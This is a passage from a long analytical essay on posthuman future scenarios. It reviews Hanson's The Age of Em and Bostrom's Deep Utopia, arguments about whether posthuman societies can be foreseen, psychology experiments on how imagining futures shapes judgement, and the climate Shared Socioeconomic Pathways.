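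Ems are posthuman by Bostrom's definition because of their speed and their good health over several subjective centuries, even if their personalities would be familiar. Few imagined worlds are worked out in as much detail. Banks, for example, imagined Orbitals without wages, so he never worked out how wages would be set there. But *The Age of Em* adds only one kind of future to the shared stock. Hanson also identifies three technologies that must be ready before ems are possible (fast computers, fine brain scans and good models of brain cells) and considers how the transition would differ depending on which came last.

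### What critics dispute

A scenario with so many dependent steps is, like the Culture, very unlikely to come true exactly as written. Hanson replies that his conclusions are tentative, and that past forecasters foresaw, at least dimly, how disruptive technologies would change society. His argument is also stronger because many of the details follow separately from the same few assumptions. Wages would still fall if ems turned out not to be religious, but if governments rationed copying, wages would stay up and much of the book would be wrong. Hanson grants that strong global coordination could limit copying, but he thinks it would take a great deal of surveillance, which would be hard to manage.

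Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, is less charitable, and judges most of the detail to be roughly the opposite of what would really happen (Econlib, 2016). He also thinks Hanson's attempts to calm his readers backfire. Hanson reminds them that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few centuries ago, lived near subsistence. Caplan doubts this would comfort a middle-class American whose child was about to live that way. Hanson tells readers who find the em world repellent that they should try hard to see it as its residents do before they disown their descendants.

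The doubling time is another weak point. One reader, commenting on Econlib, found a monthly doubling perfectly reasonable because an em needs only hardware, electricity and a building with a network connection, but the electricity requires power stations that someone has to build. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, which applies a similar argument to AGI, contrasts America's railways, which would take a monumental effort to double, with the world's computing power, which doubles every few years. Even that is far slower than every few weeks. A shortage of physical capital would slow the growth Hanson describes, but it would push wages down further, since each new worker would have less equipment to use. His conclusion about wages is therefore better supported than his conclusion about growth.

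Hanson also assumes that ems keep human motives, even though employers can select among trillions of copies and try out tweaks. His reason is that brains are too complicated to redesign quickly. He expects the traits that support social life, and those we share with most mammals, to last longest, while the inclination towards art, sex or parenthood may weaken. This argument depends on brain science staying primitive, which is plausible over a year or two of calendar time but much less so over the thousand or more years of work that successive em scientists could do in that time.

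The most damaging problem for Hanson's scenario is that a different kind of AI came first. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but companies already sell language models that write, program and answer questions, and these learn from text rather than brain scans. The scenario requires a substantial period in which ems have no cheap rivals. It now looks more likely that other AI systems will be doing most of the work Hanson gives to ems by the time emulation is possible, if it ever is. He considered faster progress in AI software as a variation on his scenario, but only briefly.

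The economic half of the book survives this fairly well. A company can train a language model once and run many copies, so *T/N* becomes small, and the argument about wages applies to any software that can replace a worker. The sociological half does not survive, because clans, em marriages and em religion all depend on workers who used to be people. Some of Hanson's reassurance about the rest of us also depends on this. He expects ems to feel grateful to humans and to treat them much as we treat retirees, whom we rarely kill or rob. A machine that never had a human childhood may have less reason to feel grateful.

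### Bostrom's solved world

Bostrom had already tried to convey the appeal of posthuman life in the short *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008), written as if by one of the reader's possible future selves, who begs the reader to bring it into existence. The future self recommends three transformations, which correspond to the three capacities in Bostrom's definition of a posthuman: make life secure against ageing and disease, expand the mind, and raise well-being. The letter contains hardly anything about society. Its imaginary writer has "no blueprint" to offer and compares describing utopia to attacking a war elephant with a pen.

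*Deep Utopia* is a much longer attempt, in an odd form. An older version of Bostrom gives a week of lectures, students interrupt him, and three friends who have gatecrashed discuss it all afterwards at the public baths. Bostrom assumes that people have built superintelligence safely, shared its benefits well, and can reshape their own minds and bodies however they like. Hanson, by contrast, keeps human nature nearly fixed and works out the society around it.

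Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In *shallow redundancy*, machines do all the paid work. His answer is a culture of leisure, in which schools and customs teach people to enjoy art, sport, nature, food and conversation. *Deep redundancy* affects leisure too. Nobody needs to exercise, because tiny robots can condition the body during sleep, and nobody needs to study, because an AI can edit knowledge straight into the brain. The blogger Daniel Smith observes that even Bill Gates, who doesn't have to work, still has to brush his own teeth, but he wouldn't have to in what Bostrom calls a "post-instrumental" world.

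The Independent reports that Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against the futility this might bring. These are pleasure, richer experience, activity for its own sake, artificial purpose, and ties to other people and their traditions. Artificial purpose means setting oneself a goal that nobody needs to reach, as climbers do on Everest. Ties to others can create tasks that a machine can't take over. For example, a handmade present expresses something that a better present from a robot would not.

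The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, arranges the answers by how strict a person is about cheating. People who don't mind cheating can have permanent bliss through direct brain stimulation. Those who find that contemptible can appreciate art with greatly improved minds, and anyone worried about running out of art can drink tea, since Bostrom suggests that the 162,330th cup may be as good as one from a century earlier. People who want a risk of failure can play sport. Those who insist on making a difference are harder to satisfy. One person could vow to be miserable unless another climbs Everest, which gives the climber somebody to rescue from misery, but Alexander finds this gimmicky. For the strictest, Bostrom falls back on religious ritual and on honouring the wishes of dead relatives, because a robot can't fast on a believer's behalf.

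Bostrom also questions whether meaning requires making a difference. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, and redundant people can't produce any. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating the good might be enough. He develops this idea into his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", under which people in utopia could still have very meaningful lives.

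### What reviewers accepted and rejected

Matthew Hammerton, a philosopher at Singapore Management University, finds the case for a leisure culture persuasive in his review, *Deep Utopia* (2024). He also considers Bostrom's theory of meaning a worthwhile contender, though not a groundbreaking one. But he complains that Bostrom neither defends the theory against its rivals nor explains how to weigh great pleasure against a lack of purpose. Without that explanation, we can't tell whether the compensations make up for the loss of purpose. Agatonović (2025) raises the related worry that work has traditionally been a way for people to realise themselves.

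Alexander doubts that sport and religion would survive. If scientists could predict from someone's genes and training exactly how much they would lift, a weightlifting contest would be a formality, and if everyone had a robot body, the best body would win. Faith would change too if superintelligent minds worked out which religion was true. Alexander is most interested in an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, which is to have zones where utopia is suspended and a climber who falls really dies. Such zones would raise hard political questions, such as whether to rescue someone who changes their mind halfway down a crevasse, but Bostrom says little about politics.

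Alexander's other complaint is that none of Bostrom's short stories shows people living in the utopia. The stories include one about a fox and one about a space heater that acquires a vast fortune. After finishing the book, Alexander isn't sure he could write a story set in the utopia himself. Whether a reader could write one is a fair test of the book's depth, and *Deep Utopia* does poorly on it. Readers learn a great deal about what might make a posthuman life worth living, but hardly anything about what an ordinary day in that life would be like.

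Other reviewers reject the premise of a world without problems. Calum Chace finds it implausible because solving one problem has always revealed others, and he prefers a "protopia" that gets slightly better every day. Protopia somewhat resembles "viatopia", the philosopher William MacAskill's term for a society well placed to find its way to a very good future.

Hanson also reviewed the book, in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* on Overcoming Bias. He thinks creatures like us are quite unlikely to stay rich, at peace and in control of a world full of far more capable beings. Part of the reason is in his own book, where copying keeps ems near subsistence. Something would have to prevent such copying for everyone in Bostrom's world to stay rich. Hanson also thinks Bostrom has asked what a Western academic of today would enjoy, and points out that Bostrom hardly mentions honour, conquest or having countless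 descendants, which many people in the past wanted very much. This criticism counts most against the book's range, because most of the many ways it describes to spend eternity would suit the same sort of person.

### Can anyone reason about posthuman societies?

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the best-known argument that all this is futile. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicts that technology will create greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because we run simulations in our heads. Minds that run them even faster would soon build still better minds. He calls this the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded", and reports that science fiction writers were already hitting "an opaque wall across the future".

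Vinge would not have considered *The Age of Em* an exception. He separates "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He says a dog's mind running at high speed might live for a thousand years without reaching a single human insight. Hanson's ems are only weakly superhuman, so they would be on the near side of the wall.

Hanson had answered Vinge long before he wrote the book, in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 collection of replies. Vinge had compared humans trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson rejects the comparison because goldfish seem unable to understand anything abstract, while humans have general language and reasoning. He sees little reason why somebody couldn't explain a new concept of mind to us. He also doubts that intelligence would explode, since the easiest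 improvements come first and later ones get harder. Instead of Vinge's wall, he sees "a fog of possibilities" that thickens with distance.

Another contributor to the collection argues that even if we never know what a posthuman's bliss feels like, we may still be able to predict what the posthuman will do to get more of it. If we know which values the most powerful beings have, we can guess that they will rearrange their surroundings to suit those values. If many of them compete, we can use economics to predict something about how they will behave. The contributor adds that if nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to steer towards a good one.

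The philosopher David Roden makes a more careful case for ignorance in *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013). He begins with the "Wide Human", the network of interdependent people, tools, languages and institutions, which includes even toothbrushes and farm animals. Something becomes posthuman when technical change lets it leave this network and function on its own, or when it descends from something that did. By this definition, a society of ems that ran its own factories would probably be posthuman once it could do without us, even though every em had once been a person with a human job.

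Roden argues that we can't foresee such a disconnection because nothing like it has happened before. Many different technologies might cause one, and we can be sure a technology works only once we have a working model. The important features of posthuman life may therefore emerge only as the process unfolds. But he denies that posthumans must be incomprehensible. Once they exist, we could study them, perhaps with the help of go-betweens who think in both human and posthuman ways. He even concludes that we have an interest in creating or becoming posthumans because we can't evaluate them beforehand, which is an alarming reason for anyone who worries that the experiment might go badly.

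In a later book, *Posthuman Life*, Roden adds that we can't anticipate how posthumans will assess the world. This is a bigger problem for Bostrom than for Hanson, because Bostrom judges posthuman lives by present-day human values, which posthumans may not share. Hanson's conclusions mostly depend on constraints that apply whatever anybody values.

Physical limits are the most certain of these constraints. Signals can't outrun light, so fast minds that want to talk to one another will have to live close together, and their computers will give off heat. Competition matters only if there are many independent competitors, and a single superintelligence or a strong world government could remove it. Selection favours whoever copies themselves most successfully, but that leaves room for a huge variety of cultures. Even so, the constraints apply to some very alien cases. Roden's example of a posthuman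 nightmare is the economy in Stross's *Accelerando*, which has replaced conscious people with software agents making bids and requests. We can recognise what these agents do as trade, even though we can't imagine being one of them, if there is anything to imagine.

None of this justifies confidence in a particular forecast, and Roden is right that some possibilities may involve abilities we have no concepts for. But a scenario doesn't have to be a forecast, and Roden himself offers a good scenario. He imagines descendants who share a rich form of wordless thinking and so stop using language. In time, they might no longer have beliefs or desires of the kind a sentence can express.

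## What a thin stock of visions costs: the argument and the experiments

Roden's scenario, in which our descendants have no language, appears only in a few pages of philosophy that hardly any politician has read. People who want more posthuman scenarios think this does harm, though that isn't obvious. They argue that choices made now could affect which of these futures happens, and that decision-makers can only weigh futures they have heard of. Psychologists have tested parts of this argument, mostly on students and online volunteers, and often with events much closer than a posthuman civilisation.

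### Four claimed costs

The harm could take four forms:

- *Missed options.* People overlook a good plan because it pays off mainly in a future that nobody has described to them.
- *Undervalued stakes.* People who can't picture a good long-term future do too little to protect it.
- *Misplaced trust.* People who know only one story well treat it as more likely than it is.
- *No common reference points.* Groups that need to agree about the future don't know the same scenarios, so each has to start by explaining what it hopes for or fears.

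*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* argues for the first two. Planners who can picture a good outcome can work backwards to the decisions and institutions that might lead to it, whereas "not a catastrophe" covers far too many futures to guide planning. Constantly thinking about catastrophe can also paralyse people. *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, an article on the psychology of ideal societies, makes a similar but more general argument. It says the most basic function of utopian thinking is to supply an alternative, since people can strive for a different society once they have one in mind. A dystopia can also guide people by showing them what to avoid.

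These problems have different remedies. A wider range of scenarios would help with missed options, but a single well-known good future might be enough to make people see the stakes as higher. Common reference points depend on how widely the scenarios are known, so even a rather dull set would do if everybody knew it.

### How one missing future changes a choice

In an invented example, a world assembly has to write the law on digital minds. Plan A settles the law permanently now, and plan B lets each generation rewrite it. In one possible future, digital minds are copied human workers, much as in Hanson's book, and a permanent law prevents a lot of quarrelling. In another, technology stalls, digital minds stay rare and the law matters less. In a third, digital minds gradually give up language, as Roden imagines our descendants doing, and a permanent law based on spoken consent leaves them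 without any rights.

| | Copied workers | Stalled technology | Minds without language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A (settle permanently) | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Plan B (keep options open) | 7 | 3 | 8 |

Suppose the assembly has heard of only the first two futures and thinks they are equally likely. Plan A's expected payoff is (10 + 4)/2 = 7, and plan B's is (7 + 3)/2 = 5. Plan A is also better in each of the two futures, so revising the odds would give the members no reason to prefer plan B, and they might never have drafted it.

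Now somebody describes the third future. Call its probability *p*, and split the rest evenly between the other two. The payoffs become

*A = 7(1 − p)*

*B = 5(1 − p) + 8p = 5 + 3p*

Plan B is better when 5 + 3*p* is greater than 7 − 7*p*, that is, when *p* is above 0.2. At a probability of 0.3, plan B scores 5.9 against 4.9. The threshold depends on how the assembly divides the remaining probability. It falls to about 0.11 if all of the remainder goes to stalled technology and rises to about 0.27 if all of it goes to copied workers.

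The same arithmetic shows how an extra scenario can do damage. Suppose the true probability of the third future is only 0.02, so that plan A is better by 6.86 to 5.06. Members who don't know how to weigh the three futures might give each a probability of one third. That puts *p* well above 0.2, so hearing a persuasive scenario leads them to choose the wrong plan. Extreme payoffs make this mistake easier. If plan B were worth 800 in the third future instead of 8, a probability of about one in 400 would be enough to change the choice, and nobody can estimate the chance of a posthuman future that precisely.

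Plan B resembles what *Mapping Positive Visions* calls "waypoint futures", in which humanity avoids permanent choices until it understands more. This approach assumes that learning more is worth the delay. In the example, the delay loses three points if digital minds turn out to be copied workers and one point if technology stalls.

To know whether an unlisted future favours plan A or plan B, the assembly has to know something about that future. Even if it never heard about minds without language, it could set aside some probability for futures nobody has thought of and favour flexible plans on principle, which is roughly Bostrom's reason for keeping options open. This is sensible up to a point, but flexibility isn't always safer, since a future tyrant could also rewrite a law that each generation is free to rewrite.

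The example proves that a missing future can change the best choice, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The argument for the claim about missed options is sound, but the claim doesn't seem to have been tested directly. A direct test would compare decision-makers who know many posthuman futures with others who know few, to see which group finds better plans.

### What people think extinction would take away

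The claim that people undervalue the stakes has much better evidence. It starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the second would destroy humanity's entire future.

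Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a version of this on the public. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of people, a figure chosen to make recovery more believable. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted those who chose the difference between 80 per cent and 100 per cent as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

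Some participants read only the outcomes. Others also read a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct. Another group read that the survivors' descendants would live for a very long time in a world better than today's "in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression.

| Sample | Bare outcomes | Reminder of the long term | Very good future described |
|---|---|---|---|
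| British public (1,251 people) | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American public (855) | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students (196) | 37% | Not tested | 77% |
| People whose top cause is reducing existential risk (71) | 86% | Not tested | 95% |

The percentages leave out everyone who gave a different ranking, including about a third of the Oxford students who read the bare outcomes. The effect is still large if we count these people as not finding extinction uniquely bad. The British figures then become 19 and 67 per cent, the American ones 16 and 60, and the Oxford ones 24 and 65. In the last row of the table, the difference between 86 and 95 per cent could easily be due to chance.

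Schubert and colleagues also tested two other versions on the public. When the victims were zebras, 44 per cent of the British sample found extinction uniquely bad, and when the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, 47 per cent did. The American shares rose less, to 35 per cent for zebras and 29 per cent for sterility, and the second rise could be due to chance. This suggests that people normally focus on the deaths, which are nearly as numerous if a fifth of humanity survives.

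In an earlier survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that 78 per cent thought human extinction would be bad. On average, respondents expected the future to be about as good as the present. Those who expected a better future tended to rate extinction as worse, with a correlation of 0.51.

These results support the claim about undervalued stakes, but they don't show that people need richer visions. About half of the rise in the British sample, and a little over two fifths in the American one, came from the reminder, which contained no picture of the future. The utopia was three sentences long and hardly a detailed vision. Nobody in it had become posthuman, and it didn't describe what people do all day.

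The researchers also stated as fact that the good future would follow. People who are told for certain that survival leads to bliss can reasonably conclude that extinction would be a greater loss. Readers of Banks's Culture novels get no such assurance. The participants who read about utopia, unlike those who read the bare version, were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. So the experiment is better evidence about the effect of beliefs than about the effect of imagination. A fairer test of the value of scenarios would compare the judgements of people given a novel or a worked-out world with those of people given only a bare statement that the future could be good.

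The word "undervalued" is also accurate only if Parfit was right. Someone who thinks that morality is about the people who exist, and that we can't wrong people by failing to create them, may conclude after careful thought that extinction is only slightly worse than near-extinction. Participants who did better on a short test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to side with Parfit. That is only mild evidence for his view, but it suggests that some people would change their first answers if they thought about the question more.

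The team behind the original study also ran the American and Oxford replications, and no independent group appears to have repeated the comparison. The closest recent work is *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), which shares one author with the earlier paper. Between 66 and 70 per cent of its American and Chinese respondents thought extinction within about a century would be bad. But when Americans ranked eight issues for society, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

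In a separate experiment, Coleman and colleagues tried to change how much priority people give to preventing extinction. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should become society's top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million. The comparison made the stakes of extinction more obvious, and the typical answer in that group was 9.5 per cent, against 20 per cent in the other. Yet both groups gave preventing extinction almost the same priority relative to healthcare, education and other issues. A good scenario may therefore persuade people that more is at stake without changing what they want governments to spend money on.

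### Why a familiar story seems likely

Concern about misplaced trust goes back to experiments from the 1970s. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would get into a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of its win-loss record didn't differ. In both experiments, students who also explained the event were no more affected than those who only imagined it.

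The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman (1973) explored in *Availability* through experiments with 877 people. We judge how common or probable something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. This often works, because common things tend to be easier to recall. But vivid things and things we have thought about recently are also easier to recall, so someone who has just spent ten minutes picturing a Carter victory can easily bring one to mind.

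Imagining an event can also affect behaviour. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes experiments by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter from 1982. People who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe when a company offered it.

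Sherman and colleagues also found that trying to imagine catching a disease could make people think it less likely if the disease was hard to imagine. This matters because some posthuman futures are much easier to picture than others. A robot with a gun is easy to picture, but a society of minds without beliefs or desires is very hard, and a reader who tries and fails may come away thinking it less likely than before. If so, adding strange scenarios to the shared stock could strengthen the familiar ones unless writers made the strange ones easy to imagine.

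The conditions in these experiments were very different from those of watching films or reading novels. Carroll's students knew that the election was real and close, and they gave their estimates straight after imagining the result. Nobody in these experiments spent years with a story. Some of the effects do last, since people asked to explain a theory were still more confident in it a week later. Real planners also make related mistakes. Climate researchers, for example, presented an extreme emissions scenario as the expected course of events. The experiments support the claim that imagining a future makes it seem more likely, but they don't show that the *Terminator* films have changed anybody's estimate of the risk from AI.

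### How a second story helps

If one story becomes too credible, considering another may make it less so. Hirt and Markman (1995) tested this in three experiments in *Multiple Explanation*. In the first, 307 students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. The evidence was deliberately balanced so that it didn't show whether taking risks makes someone better at the job. Students who then explained why risk-takers might do better estimated a strong positive correlation of 0.65. Those who explained the opposite estimated −0.17, and a group that explained nothing estimated 0.32. Students who explained two different relationships gave estimates between 0.26 and 0.33, regardless of which two they explained or in what order.

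The third experiment is closer to a choice among several futures. In May and June 1993, Hirt and Markman gave 115 baseball followers detailed reports on the seven teams in one division. Most participants then explained how the Montreal Expos might have finished first, and some of these afterwards also explained how another team might have won. All participants estimated the chance that the Expos would win.

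| What participants explained | Average estimate for the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a win by the Cardinals | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a win by the Cubs | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team they chose | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a win by the Marlins | 64% |

The Marlins were playing their first season, and hardly anyone thought they could win. People who explained how the Marlins might win were almost as confident in the Expos as if they had never considered another team. A collection that sets one serious posthuman future beside several silly ones could have the same problem, because readers may treat the weakness of the alternatives as evidence for the serious one.

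Explaining a plausible rival also led participants to consider teams nobody had asked them about. They ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher than did people who had explained only an Expos win, even though most of them had written nothing about the Phillies. The Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it. This is the best indirect evidence about missed options, since it suggests that hearing one good alternative can prompt people to look for more. But the participants were choosing among seven teams they had just read about, whereas people thinking about posthuman futures have no ready-made list of described options.

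Hirt, Kardes and Markman report in *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives* that thinking of alternatives on one topic can also improve judgements on an unrelated one. They note that the method seems to work if people find the alternatives easy to generate. Someone who struggles to think of five posthuman futures may conclude that there aren't five worth considering, and a ready-made collection could help by supplying some of them.

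Hirt and Markman's second experiment complicates the case for imagining a variety of outcomes. Participants explained why one side might win a match narrowly and then why the same side might win by a lot, or the other way round. This removed the bias about as well as explaining a win for the opponents did. So even a second story about a robot revolt might make people less sure of the first, if the revolt came about differently. Variety among outcomes is valuable for other reasons, including the one in the world assembly example, but people may not need much of it to stop trusting a single story too much.

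"Removing the bias" means returning to the estimates of people who had explained nothing, which weren't necessarily accurate. That group gave the Expos 46 per cent but ranked the Phillies slightly higher on average. If they would have given the Phillies at least as much, which seems likely, the two teams would have had at least 92 per cent between them. That would have left at most 8 per cent for the other five teams, most of which had looked like reasonable contenders. A second story can remove the bias from the first without giving people a sensible view of the whole field.

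### When scenarios make judgement worse

A richer scenario can mislead people because detail makes it more convincing. A combination of claims, like the four assumptions behind the Culture, can't be more likely than any one of them alone. Judging it to be more likely is called the conjunction fallacy.

Ten years after their paper on availability, Tversky and Kahneman published a study that included professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group gave a higher figure, even though the second scenario could not happen without the first. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the whole story feel more likely.

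Adding detail to a scenario therefore has a drawback. Hanson's chapters on em cities and em marriages give us far more to plan with than a sentence about copied minds would, but they also make his future easier to believe. A planner can use the detail and still estimate the scenario's probability from its basic assumptions alone.

Adding scenarios can cause a related error. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected experts' political forecasts for about two decades, describes exercises in which experts worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, they tended to rate many of the outcomes as more likely, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 per cent. Experts who drew on many different ideas, and who were normally better forecasters, made this mistake more than those who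 relied on one big theory, apparently because they could see some merit in every story.

This is compatible with Hirt and Markman's finding that participants became less confident in the Expos when they considered a rival. Those participants gave a probability for one team only, so nobody could check whether their probabilities for all seven would have added up to 100%. A person can lower their estimate for the familiar future and still assign too much probability to all the unfamiliar ones.

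Forecasters can scale every figure down until the total is 100, but this doesn't remove the advantage of the more vivid story. Suppose the members of the world assembly give minds without language 10 per cent, which is about right, and the other two futures 45 per cent each. After reading a moving novel about these minds, they raise the 10 to 40 and leave the others alone. The total is now 130, and scaling it down gives minds without language 31 per cent. This is still above the threshold of 20 per cent, so they switch to plan B even though plan A is better. A safer approach is to settle the odds before anybody reads the detailed version, or at least to decide in advance how much evidence would justify changing them.

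There is surprisingly little research on whether scenario planning as a whole improves judgement. Phadnis (2017) found only three earlier experiments on how it affects managers' judgements. All used students, and the two that measured confidence reached opposite conclusions. (In later field trials, which *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long‐range Investment Decisions* reports, working experts became neither more nor less confident overall.)

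### Ideal societies and willingness to act

People might also neglect the future because they have nothing to hope for, even if they understand the stakes. Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018), in *Functions of Utopia*, looked at whether thinking about an ideal society makes people more willing to change their own.

In one experiment, 201 Americans either described their own utopia or went straight to a questionnaire. Those who had described a utopia were more willing to volunteer, donate or speak up for change, scoring 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 4.3 for the others. They were also less satisfied with their society and less inclined to think it fair. They didn't show a stronger wish to escape into fantasy, contrary to what critics of utopian thinking might have expected. But in an accompanying survey, people who generally liked thinking about ideal societies found daydreams about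 them more appealing.

Another experiment, with 197 people, suggests that order matters. People who described a utopia, or a utopia followed by their present society, became more willing to act. Those who described the present first and the utopia second were no more willing than people who hadn't thought about utopia at all. Fernando and colleagues think the ideal works as a standard, and that people have to compare their society with it to feel the difference. A scenario that ends by returning the reader to the present may therefore motivate better than one that ends in the distant future.

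This supports part of the claim about undervalued stakes, because it shows that visions can increase people's wish to act. But the participants reported their intentions a few minutes after writing a paragraph, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone later volunteered. The participants also wrote the utopias themselves, which took about five minutes in the accompanying survey. If people can motivate themselves this way, a lack of published visions may not be what keeps them from acting.

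A utopia's appeal may depend on the kind of society it describes. *Greens or space invaders* (Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, 2020) compared a "Green" utopia with a "Sci-Fi" one, and participants associated the Green one with warmth and other good qualities. Posthuman visions are more like the Sci-Fi utopia, so an author who wants people to work towards one can't assume that it will appeal to them as much as a Green utopia would.

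### Whether shared scenarios help people agree

The claim about common reference points is the hardest to test in a laboratory, because it concerns effects on groups that take years to appear. The closest study is *Profiles of an Ideal Society* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2022). Most people in its samples from Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States favoured one of four kinds of utopia, labelled Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist and Religious. The same kinds appeared across the countries, in different proportions.

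The researchers suggest that these shared visions may provide common ground for conversations across borders, but they didn't test this by bringing people together to talk. The result could count against the claim that a thin stock prevents agreement, because people in four countries ended up with similar ideals without any agreed canon. But similar ideals don't guarantee a common reference point. An Australian and a Chinese futurist may want much the same world but have no name for it that both recognise, or they may use the same word for worlds that differ in who owns the machines.

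A direct test would be easy to design, but nobody seems to have run one with posthuman futures. Researchers could ask groups to negotiate a policy on digital minds, with every member of some groups reading the same six scenarios and each member of the others reading a different six. They could then compare how quickly the groups agreed and whether their agreements still looked good in a future nobody had read about. Shared scenarios could also do harm, since a group whose members all know the same six futures may quickly agree on a plan that fails in a seventh.

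## Climate pathways: a scenario canon in regular use

Climate researchers have come closer than anyone to trying out a shared set of futures, though without a control group. Since 2017 they have used the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five stories about how human society might develop up to 2100. The stories don't include posthumans, but they are the clearest example of a scenario canon that people maintain and use. Together with the previous set, they also show how a famous scenario can mislead even specialists.

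### Five stories and a grid

The designers of the SSPs started by asking how hard a society would find it to cut its emissions (mitigation) and to cope with the warming that happens anyway (adaptation). They wrote one story for each combination of easy and hard, and a fifth for the middle.

| Pathway | Mitigation | Adaptation | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | Easy | Easy | Countries cooperate, waste less and invest in health and education |
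| SSP2, middle of the road | Medium | Medium | Present trends broadly continue |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | Hard | Hard | Nationalism revives and countries turn inwards |
| SSP4, inequality | Easy | Hard | A rich minority has clean technology, while most people can't afford to protect themselves |
| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | Hard | Easy | Coal, oil and gas make the world rich enough to pay for its defences |

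Demographers and economists then worked out what each story would mean for population and income. Other teams fed these figures into integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, the energy system and land use to estimate emissions.

The basic stories contain no climate policy, which researchers add in the next step. They combine the five societies with several levels of radiative forcing, which is roughly the extra heat that human activity traps, in watts per square metre. Each label names a cell in the resulting grid. SSP2-4.5, for example, is the middle-of-the-road society with a forcing of 4.5 watts in 2100. To fill a cell, a team linked its economic model to a simple climate model and adjusted a carbon price or an emissions limit until the forcing matched the target.

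Some cells stayed empty. No team could get SSP3, with its rival countries, down to 2.6 watts per square metre, and only SSP5 burned enough fossil fuel to reach 8.5. An empty cell is still a finding, since it means that, judging by the models, a society of that kind won't produce that climate.

### From nationalism to degrees of warming

In SSP3, worries about security and competitiveness lead governments to put up trade barriers and concentrate on problems at home. They spend little on education, and birth rates in poor countries stay high. In the original projections, the world population is about 12.6 billion in 2100.

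*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. In the story behind the highest-emissions scenario, called High, governments abandon their existing climate policies. Solar panels and batteries get cheaper more slowly, perhaps because the materials are scarce and countries no longer trade them freely.

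One of the integrated assessment models turned this into emissions. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) reports that emissions under High are 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100 and total 3,820 billion tonnes from 2024 to 2100. He ran these emissions through 841 versions of a simple climate model. The middle result was 3.3 °C of warming by 2100, compared with the late nineteenth century, and nine in ten results fell between 2.6 and 4.4 °C. The world passes 2 °C in the 2040s and 3 °C in the 2080s.

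Total emissions explain most of the difference in temperature between scenarios. Medium, in which present policies continue, emits about 1,000 billion tonnes less than High and ends 0.4 °C cooler. SSP5-8.5, the hottest scenario of the previous set, emits about 3,800 billion tonnes more than High and ends 1.4 °C hotter. At the high end of the range, every extra 1,000 billion tonnes therefore adds about 0.4 °C. A reader who disagrees with part of a scenario's story can use this ratio to estimate how much that part affects the temperature.

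The High scenario could have assumed a different society. The modelling teams found that SSP3 and SSP5 led to similar emissions, and Van Vuuren and colleagues preferred SSP3 because its people would struggle more with the consequences. Climate models don't distinguish between the two societies because they respond only to emissions, as climate scientists note on the blog RealClimate (2026). The choice of society matters to researchers who study damage, because the same flood does much more harm in a poor and divided world than in one well protected by sea walls.

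The economic models behind High leave out climate damage, so harvests and incomes in the scenario develop as if the weather had never changed, despite the warming. Van Vuuren and colleagues exclude the damage because other researchers add it later and would otherwise count it twice. They acknowledge that their scenarios aren't complete pictures of future worlds, but the omission lets different specialists each work on their own part of the same future.

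### What keeps the set in use

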